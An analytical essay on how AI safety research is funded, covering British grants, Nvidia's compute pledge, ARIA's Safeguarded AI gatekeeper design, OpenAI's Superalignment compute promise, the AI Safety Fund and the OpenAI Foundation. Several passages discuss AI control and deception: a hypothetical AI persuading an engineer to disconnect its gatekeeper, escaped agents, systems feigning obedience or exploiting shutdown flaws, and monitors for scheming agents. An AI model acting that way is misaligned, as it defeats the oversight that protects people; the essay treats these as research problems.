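Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The first 60 winners, about one in 13 applications, came from eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average award was about £450,000, several times the 2015 Future of Life Institute average. Griffin lists LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, among the winners. Bengio and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sit on the project's advisory board. This doesn't show that either influenced an award, and the 2015 competition had similar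 overlaps.

It is less clear how much remains to be spent. In February the government said £27 million was available through the fund, with a second round still to come. The AI Security Institute now reports that the first round alone awarded more than £27 million, which implies that the second needs new money. The £27 million, about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used for the launch, is much less than Coefficient Giving's later $160 million for Resolution.

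### Nvidia's computing power

In October 2026, Nvidia, whose chips train and run most advanced AI models, made the biggest pledge by a company to British safety research. It promised computing capacity worth $50 million a year for five years to support work on the safety and security of AI agents. British cloud companies will supply the capacity, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

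The pledge would help, because experiments on agents are expensive to run and universities have far less computing power than AI companies. But it doesn't cover researchers' salaries, so it will be worth most to groups that already have grants from someone else. The $250 million figure is Nvidia's own valuation, and the price it puts on computing on its own chips may be well above what the gift costs it.

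Most of the computing capacity is for the wider research community, and the rest will go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not yet explained how the capacity would be divided. According to webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people, while SOFAIR explores new open-source designs for AI. Both descriptions sound at least partly like capability research. Nvidia has reserved the capacity for safety and security, but someone will have to decide whether, for example, a more reliable way for agents to learn on the job qualifies.

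Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, justified the pledge by saying that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the hardware used to build more capable AI. Public alarm also explains the timing. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reported the pledge in the context of months of concern over cyberattacks by AI agents, including the one on Hugging Face.

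### How Safeguarded AI was meant to work

When ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began, its founding director, David Dalrymple, wanted safety guarantees for AI of the sort that people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to an ARIA summary of the programme. This goal was much more ambitious than testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, because a system may behave differently in a situation that nobody tried.

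The design has three main parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves. A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable. A **proof certificate** shows that, if the world model is right, the system's actions will meet the specification. A computer can check each step of the certificate, so people don't need to trust whoever wrote it. A "gatekeeper" then allows an AI system to act only within the limits that the proof covers.

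For example, suppose an AI system controls the outlet of a storm-water tank that overflows at 10 metres. In the world model, rain raises the water by at most 1 metre an hour, and a fully open outlet lowers it by 1.5 metres an hour. The specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. The gatekeeper checks the level every hour. It lets the AI control the outlet if the level is below 9 metres, and otherwise opens the outlet fully for the next hour.

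The proof covers two cases. If the water starts the hour below 9 metres, the worst the AI can do is keep the outlet shut, and the water stays below

9 + 1 = 10 metres

If it starts between 9 and 10 metres, the outlet is open, and an hour later the water is at most

10 + 1 − 1.5 = 9.5 metres

The tank therefore never overflows. The proof doesn't refer to how the AI thinks, so it holds for a brilliant system with terrible goals as well as for a simple one.

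The guarantee doesn't hold if the world model is wrong. A storm that adds 2 metres an hour could raise the water from 8.9 metres to 10.9 and overflow the tank. If engineers know that the chance of such a storm is at most one in 1,000 each year, they can instead guarantee that the yearly risk of overflow is at most one in 1,000, provided that the rest of the model is right. The specification can also be bad, as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities document warned. The tank might stay safe while its outlet floods a street further down the hill.

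Somebody also has to choose the specification, and the people on that street might want a different one from the tank's owner. ARIA invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on this problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, it said it wanted the technology to be governable through "representative processes of collective deliberation and decision making". This was ethical-impact research inside a controllability programme, and it at least gave somebody the job of asking whose wishes a system should follow.

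### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA originally split the programme into three technical areas. It changed all of them to some degree in and after November 2025.

| Technical area | Original job | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | A common language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs | Much broader, and now the centre of the programme |
| 2. Machine learning | Use advanced AI to help experts build world models, and train systems that people can verify | Cancelled |
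| 3. Applications | Show that the method works on real problems | More emphasis on cybersecurity |

ARIA planned to make the second area one of the programme's largest investments. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for the area's main phase, about 30% of the programme's £59 million, to fund a single team. The call by ARIA (2025) closed on October 1, 2025, and the winner was to work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA dropped the plan less than two months after the call closed.

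In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the decision to how quickly the leading AI models were improving. If general-purpose models would soon be able to use ARIA's tools, there was less reason to train specialised systems to do so. ARIA therefore decided to focus on building better tools. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* describes an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to produce work that comes with formal proofs.

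The change looks sensible, because an £18 million team could hardly compete with companies that spend billions on their models, whereas a toolkit becomes more useful as those models improve. Cybersecurity is also a much easier place to begin than medicine or the climate. Researchers can prove things about a computer program from its own code, which describes its behaviour far more exactly than any equation describes a hospital. But the change also narrows the original ambition. Software without a certain kind of security flaw is very valuable, and it makes an escaped AI agent's attacks harder, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the agent will do.

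The episode also shows how hard it is for a public funder to plan AI research. ARIA has more freedom than most, and its total budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but it still spent months preparing a competition that AI progress made obsolete before anyone had won it. Cancelling early was better than spending £18 million on a plan ARIA no longer believed in, though applicants lost the time they had spent applying.

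ARIA also has a governance problem. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA's funding, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. The second question matters because a toolkit meant for the leading AI models could affect Anthropic's business in many ways, and it would be hard to list all the relevant decisions in advance.

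### Can people control a more capable system?

Some researchers think that no programme of this kind can ever deliver full control. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made the most exact version of this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will finish or run forever.

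Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody could build a containment system guaranteed to recognise every harmful thing a superintelligent machine might do, because such a machine could run any program at all, and no checker can always tell whether running a program will harm people. Suppose a perfect checker did exist. For any program P, one could build a program Q that runs P in a sealed simulation and does something harmful once P finishes. Q would be harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P finishes. But Turing showed that no program can work that out for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

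The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on demanding assumptions, including that computers have unlimited memory. With a fixed amount of memory, a checker could in principle follow a program until the program finished or repeated an earlier state. This doesn't help much in practice, since just 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

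A more important assumption is that the checker must give a correct verdict on every program. Real safety engineers can decline to give one. A cautious checker approves a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety and rejects everything else, including many safe programs. Turing's result allows such a checker, and ARIA's gatekeeper is one. The same theorem rules out a perfect detector of software crashes, but engineers have still proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 does what its specification requires. The storm-water tank works for the same reason. The gatekeeper limits what the AI can do to the water, so nobody has to predict what the AI will do.

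The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. It applies even to programs on a 1950s computer with enough memory, so it can't explain why a more capable system would be harder to control than a less capable one. A better, though less formal, explanation is that a more capable system is more likely to find actions that its designers left out of the world model. For example, the tank's AI might persuade an engineer to disconnect the gatekeeper, and a proof about water levels can't rule that out. The designers could add the engineer to the model, but then they would need mathematics that predicts how people respond to a very persuasive machine.

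Bounded guarantees therefore look achievable for a tank, a chip or a piece of software, where people can list the ways the system affects the world. They look much less achievable for an assistant that talks to millions of people and uses the whole internet. ARIA originally planned to have AI help experts write much larger models. This might extend the guarantees to more tasks, but people would still have to judge whether those models were accurate.

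In a November 2026 letter quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

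### What each view implies for spending

A funder convinced that full control is impossible should stop paying for methods that promise it. The money would do more good spent on preventing people from building uncontrollable systems, through measures such as inspections, limits on computing power and research on how countries could verify an agreement. Research on the limits of control would also be good value, because a few mathematicians cost very little compared with the programmes that a convincing negative result could lead funders to redirect.

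The theorem also applies to value alignment. The construction with P and Q works for almost any property of a program's behaviour, so no checker can decide for every possible AI system whether it will always act on human values. A funder who rejects control research because of the theorem would also have to reject any alignment research that depends on such a test. It remains possible to design a system so that its good behaviour can be proved from the start, but this is the same as the bounded reply.

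A funder who accepts that reply still faces the problem of cost. Each new use needs its own world model and specification, and a proof about the water tank is useless for a railway. On this view, ARIA's turn towards shared tools makes good sense, because the toolkit is a public good that no single user would pay for, while the water company can pay to model its own tank. Public money would also be well spent on specifications for uses that affect many people, since lawyers and the public can contribute as much to these as mathematicians.

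On the bounded view, guarantees for tanks and software protect people only if someone keeps unbounded systems out of jobs where a failure would be disastrous. Research grants can't do that, and companies will be tempted to use the more flexible unbounded systems. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Acting on that principle would mean barring some systems from some jobs until a guarantee exists, and paying inspectors to enforce the ban.

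## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's AI Forge rely on AI companies for models to study and some of their resources. The companies also employ safety researchers, but outsiders rarely learn what those teams cost. OpenAI's Superalignment team is an exception, because the company announced the team's share of computing power at the start and people who knew the team later described what it received.

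### Four years to solve alignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) began its case for the team by warning that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction. Developers were aligning their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. This stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so OpenAI expected it to fail on systems much smarter than the raters. The company gave the new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years to solve the core technical problems.

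The deadline reflected when the world might need a solution, which is not evidence of how long it would take to find one. OpenAI's evidence that the problem was tractable was weaker: some ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. OpenAI admitted that the team might not succeed.

The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. AI systems would help people judge answers too difficult to judge unaided. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train models with bad goals to test whether its methods detected them. The aim was value alignment, but much of this work belongs under controllability.

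The plan is circular, since people would have to trust the automated researcher before it could help them decide which AI systems to trust. Starting with a human-level researcher reduces this problem, because people can still check its work. Resolution's plan to automate part of alignment theory has the same problem.

### What happened to the 20%

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody ever explained how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

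The wording also fixed the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units of computing a year, and that the company's total then doubled annually. Over four years it would use

100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units

On the generous reading, Superalignment would get 20 units a year, or 80 in all, which is 5.3% of the total. On the 5% reading, it would get 20 units in all, or 1.3%. The proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety would need a much clearer definition than Superalignment's share has.

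About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI almost certainly did not keep its promise of computing power while the team existed. It could argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and that most of the four years remained. The announcement said that many teams would contribute. Without accounts of what other teams used, nobody outside the company can say whether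 OpenAI has kept the promise since.

The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. That month OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, part of it from Eric Schmidt. A grants database, Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, lists a large award from OpenAI's nonprofit to Harvard for superalignment research. Funding is in some ways more secure for a university with a signed grant agreement than for an internal team that must defend its budget every quarter.

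After Leike's criticism, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said the company needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. In practice this meant concentrating on models under development rather than theories about future ones. This is defensible because real systems fail in ways that theorists don't predict. But it doesn't address the argument OpenAI had made for the team, that methods that work on today's models would stop working on much smarter ones.

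### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also jointly fund outside research. In October 2023 their association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies, Jaan Tallinn and three foundations, including Schmidt Sciences. The fund announced its first awards in November 2024 and a second set in December 2025.

In its second round, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 groups, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average grant was at least $455,000, roughly the same as in Britain's Alignment Project. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own aims. A team at the University of Illinois is testing the danger that computer-using agents might pose in cyberattacks,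 and Faculty AI is automating the search for ways to misuse models in biology. The University of Toronto is studying whether groups of AI agents can use sanctions to control one another's behavior.

Judging by their titles, all 11 projects concern controllability or misuse, and none is mainly about fairness, jobs or giving a system better goals. These topics suit the companies, which need to know before they release a model whether it would help an attacker, but the public needs to know that too.

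The fund has always been small, with a total since 2023 of about a fifteenth of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Its scope has also narrowed. The Forum, which took over management when the previous administrator closed, plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Manifund found no new awards in 2026 up to November 1 and thinks the fund is winding down. Three of the four companies that created the fund now support outside research through the Alignment Project, but none has shown signs of adding more money to the fund.

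### Where the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from

The OpenAI Foundation could in principle outspend every funder described so far. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot. That October, OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company, and the foundation took a stake of about 26% and kept control. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its year-end holdings at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

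Almost all of this wealth is therefore on paper, and the OpenAI Foundation must eventually sell shares to spend much of it. The $1 billion it planned to give in its first year of large-scale grantmaking is 0.6% of the total. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law requiring private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion.

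A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *USD1 billion is not enough OpenAI Foundation must start*, argues that a charity that expects superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything quickly. The author would be satisfied if the foundation spent, within two years, the $25 billion it has promised for disease research and AI resilience. The criticism is fair on timelines, since OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive this decade. But that would be $12.5 billion a year, more than 12 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and Coefficient already has too few people to carry out its promising projects. Medical research could absorb that much money far more easily than alignment research could.

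### What counts as safety in its programme

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", compares AI to electricity in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Early wiring caused fires and electrocuted people, until insulation, circuit breakers, independent testing and safety codes made electricity safe enough for a child to use. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and now see alignment as only one part of what is needed. This is a large change from the reasoning behind Superalignment.

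The comparison works well for frequent, limited harms, because societies can learn from them. It works much less well for losing control of a superintelligent system, since there might be no second chance. Zaremba points out that AI is developing far faster than electricity did, which makes learning from accidents harder still.

The programme has four parts, and only one is mainly about making AI systems safe:

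- **AI model safety** covers independent testing, ways to verify that models in use are safe, and alignment research. It combines controllability with value alignment.
- **Bio-resilience** covers detection of new outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medicines. These protect people from what AI might help an attacker do, and from natural pandemics too, but they don't change any AI system.
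- **Cyber-resilience** is largely for institutions that can't afford to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. It was missing from the list that Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, gave in March.
- **AI's impact on young people** pays for independent research on learning, development and relationships, which is ethical-impact work.

In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across all four parts. It hasn't said how much of that is for model safety. Even the full amount would be smaller than Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

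The foundation's other programmes are easier to follow:

| Programme | Amount | What the foundation has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | No list of grants by early November 2026 |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | First grants announced in April 2026 |
| Public health data | More than $125 million | Some recipients named in September 2026 |
| Community groups, 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | All 163 recipients for 2026 named |
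| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Applications closed on November 29, 2026 |

In early November, the latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page covered community groups, health data and help for cities, but no resilience grants. Five months after Zaremba's essay, the public couldn't see any model-safety grants from the programme. Some of the delay may be justified, since agreements take time to sign and a biosecurity grant might reveal a weakness, but neither reason explains why no model-safety grants were visible.

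The totals also depend on whether one counts commitments or payments. By late September, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, about four times what it had paid out, according to Inside Philanthropy figures relayed by Manifund. Its $1 billion goal is for approvals, so it could meet the goal with most of the money still unpaid. In December, after the foundation had met the goal, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) put payments in the hundreds of millions.

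None of these figures covers safety research alone. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but this is a guess based on the $130 million and the overall goal.

### Who controls the foundation

A critical website, *OpenAI Report Card*, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who received one of the Future of Life Institute's smaller grants in 2015. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding an independent director under an agreement with California's attorney general. The critics see the timing as public relations, though Christiano knows more about alignment than almost any other director of a foundation.

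Two directors can't remove the OpenAI Foundation's financial conflict of interest. If a grantee's research cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than it planned to give away in a year. Coefficient has promised to give away its shares in the AI safety companies it invests in, but the foundation can't do the same with its OpenAI shares without giving up its endowment and perhaps its influence over the company. Other charities had already raised concerns about the foundation's independence in January, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

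### Donations that haven't arrived

Founders and employees of AI companies may eventually give more than the companies do. The most widely circulated figure is Alexander Berger's forecast that AI wealth could add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, twice Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026. If 1% did, it would gain $400 million, though there is no good evidence for either percentage.

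Anthropic's flotation has made its shares much easier to sell, although founders and staff usually have to wait several months before selling. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80%, which is more specific than a forecast, but they could still change their minds about when to give or which causes to support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their pledges.

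Shares that a donor has already transferred to a charitable fund are the strongest evidence, because the donor can't take them back. But American law sets no deadline for many such funds to pass the money on, so a safety laboratory might wait years for it. Funders are preparing for the money anyway. According to Manifund, Coefficient appointed a director in October to expand its advice to major philanthropists. The appointment shows that Coefficient takes the forecast seriously, but it doesn't independently confirm the forecast, because Berger runs Coefficient.

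Share prices could also fall before the donors sell. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November 2026, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A fall in AI shares would shrink both the OpenAI Foundation's endowment and the Anthropic staff's donations, so having two funders offers less protection than it seems to.

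### Paying for research on your own products

Companies can influence the research they fund before it begins, which is subtler than suppressing bad results, the usual objection to company money. Mercor, which supplies human experts to train AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Small startups can apply only if they "do not sell AI training data", which rules out Mercor's competitors. Some of the support can be time with experts from Mercor's platform. Researchers might do excellent work with that help, but the fund is likely to favour questions that such experts can answer.

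OpenAI has a milder version of the same problem. In August 2026 it gave grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants invite researchers to test, challenge and build on policy ideas that OpenAI published in April. The company deserves credit for inviting criticism, but it chose the ideas that the researchers start from.

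Companies can also stop funding safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its computing power while the company was growing quickly and after it had publicly called the work essential, so a company in financial trouble would probably be even less reliable.

Defenders of company funding reply, correctly, that the companies have the most advanced models, the computing power to experiment on them and many of the people who understand them. A university can't study an unreleased model unless its developer allows it. This is a reason to give outside researchers access to the models, but that access doesn't require company funding. A company can open a model to researchers paid by someone else, and a government can require it to.

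Industry funding is a smaller threat to a tester's independence when the funder loses money from the tester's mistakes. Underwriters Laboratories, one of the independent testers that Zaremba praises, began with money from insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building and so had a strong reason to want strict tests. An AI developer, by contrast, profits from releasing a model, and much of the losses from an accident may fall on other people.

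The Astralis Foundation doesn't accept money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its pooled fund. According to a job advertisement cited by Manifund, the fund had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. This shows that a fund can grow quickly without donations from AI companies and their employees. The policy may cost Astralis more in lost donations if Anthropic's employees start giving on the scale that Berger expects. It also wouldn't necessarily exclude an outside investor whose fortune depends on AI shares.

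Yoshua Bengio applied similar reasoning to people in October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A researcher who leaves, however, loses access to unreleased models and a say in how the company uses them. Kahn's sources thought that Superalignment suffered badly when it lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. But the team's researchers had stayed inside the company and still couldn't get the computing power for their more ambitious ideas.

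Leaving could also cost employees money. In 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork. A funder acting on Bengio's advice could pay for legal help as well as salaries. If each person who left needed $500,000 a year for pay and computing, supporting 100 of them would cost $50 million a year, about a twentieth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

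## Two proposals for how much to spend

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a share of its computing power without publishing any estimate of how much the work needed. Two proposals give more general benchmarks. A group of AI researchers wants at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and an economist has estimated how much of its national income the United States should spend on avoiding extinction. Both the researchers and the economist assume that AI companies won't spend enough on their own.

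### Why companies underspend

Companies underinvest in research that also benefits others, as the American research plans argued. Suppose a safety project would cost a company $100 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Only $50 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The project's benefit to society would be ten times its cost, but the company would lose $50 million on it.

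Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay a new model for three months of safety work. If both delay, neither loses ground. But whatever one company does, the other does better by releasing early, so both release early. The Stanford economist Charles Jones called this "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an interview with Gilson (2026), and added that a company may also tell itself that it is safer than its rivals and so should stay in the race. The usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma is an outside authority, which here could bind every company at once. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026).

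*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) adds that safety is harder to see than usefulness. Customers quickly notice if a model writes better code, but nobody can easily measure a fall in the chance of a rare disaster.

The argument doesn't cover all safety work, because some of it also helps sell products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model better at summarising documents and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, so companies have good reason to pay for it. Guest and colleagues therefore want public funders to choose work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their examples include detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways, and deliberately building small models with bad goals in order to study them. Neglect alone isn't enough to justify a grant. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*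 (2024) lists other things a funder should consider, such as whether the research is promising or could do harm, and whether the funder is well placed to support it.

### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper on the risks of advanced AI. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". A revised version appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

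They argued that some safety problems won't go away as AI systems become more capable, and that far more money was going into capability. The Science version estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. These are reasons to spend more on safety, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if much of the remaining money goes to something other than capability. If a company spends $3 billion on safety and $6 billion on capability, safety gets half as much. The Logic, a Canadian news site, noted that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, so a third may have been a compromise among 24 people.

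The 2023 version named six research problems. The last column sorts them by the rule used above for the 2015 grants.

| Problem | What needs solving | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty | Capable systems can exploit weak tests, for example with false but convincing answers | Controllability and alignment |
| Robustness | Systems behave unpredictably in new situations | Controllability |
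| Interpretability | People can test large models only by trial and error | Controllability |
| Inclusive development | Systems need less bias and must reflect the values of many populations | Ethical impact and alignment |
| Risk evaluation | Developers may discover dangerous abilities only after training or release | Controllability |
| Emerging challenges | Future systems might feign obedience or exploit flaws in shutdown mechanisms | Controllability and alignment |

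The Science version added defences against AI-assisted attacks. It also suggested that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard.

Ethical use is one of the two goals the proposal names, but only one of the six problems is mainly about ethics. A company could spend the whole required third on controllability and still comply. It could also reach the target by relabelling other work as "safety". If it spent 6% of its research budget on reducing risk and 30% on making its models follow instructions, it could report 36%.

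Critics focused on another of the paper's recommendations, that companies should need a licence to develop exceptionally capable models. TIME reported that some developers and commentators had warned that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio replied that the burden would fall only on companies building the most capable models. Setting safety spending as a share of the budget is less open to this objection because the amount grows with the budget, although someone would still have to audit it.

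### Has anyone adopted it?

No major company or public funder appears to have adopted the target. OpenAI's 20% pledge to Superalignment came closest. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitoring and outside audits, but the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

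Using rough labels, Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If that share held for its whole research budget, raising it to a third would mean cutting everything else from 94% of the budget to 67%. Without cutting anything, the company would have to spend nearly eight times as much on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at companies' publications instead, but a count of papers is a poor guide to budgets because one large experiment can cost more than dozens of theoretical papers.

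The target would also be a big change for public funders. If Britain's national research funder applied it to the £1.6 billion it has committed to AI research for 2026 to 2030, about £530 million would go to safety and ethics, which is 17 times the budget of Responsible AI UK.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to use set percentages of their computing power for outside customers and for safety research, ideally with the research open to view. Governments could also prepare the power to impose such a requirement and use it only if the danger grew. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, concludes that some preparatory policy action is warranted, although the risks of automating AI research are still poorly understood. Waiting would cost less if the danger never came, but safety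 research takes time, so the money might arrive too late.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what extra computing would buy. In the reference case, capability research gets 50% of a company's computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Giving safety a third of the research computing would raise its share of the total from 5% to 18.3%. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing it gets. The rate of learning would therefore be

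0.5 + 0.5 × √(18.3 ÷ 5) = 1.46

times what it was before. Nearly four times as much computing would speed up learning by only 46%.

That can still make a large difference. When Gan raises safety's share to 14.8% by taking computing from customers, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the company does more of the safety work early. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are consequences of the assumptions, not forecasts. The model also suggests that companies that already use most of their computing for research should take the extra from capability research instead of customers. Anthropic is in that group, because at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

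### Jones's formula

The one-third proposal divides an existing research budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its output a country should give up to make extinction less likely.

Jones imagines a typical person with income *y*, who consumes *c* and spends *x* on reducing the risk, so that *c* + *x* = *y*. The chance of extinction, δ, falls as *x* rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth *V*, which a discount factor β reduces slightly because it lies in the future. The person wants to maximise

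u(c) + (1 − δ) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption today. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as the last dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* and u′(c) gives

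s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The symbols mean:

- **s** is the share of income spent on safety, so s ÷ (1 − s) is safety spending divided by consumption.
- **η** (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%.
- **δ** (delta) is the chance of extinction.
- **v** is the value of the rest of a person's life, divided by a year's consumption.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so *v* is about 180. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over the next two decades. For η he thinks at least 0.01 is plausible, which means that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Then

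0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. It gets a large answer from a small risk because people put such a high value on staying alive. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he admits there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

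### The full model

The value of η isn't really constant, because it depends on how much people already spend. Jones therefore builds a fuller model in which no amount of spending can remove some of the risk, and the rest shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed.

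With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which leaves about a third (0.5^1.58) of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount is so much larger than in the simple example mainly because η is 0.275 in this model, far above the 0.01 used there.

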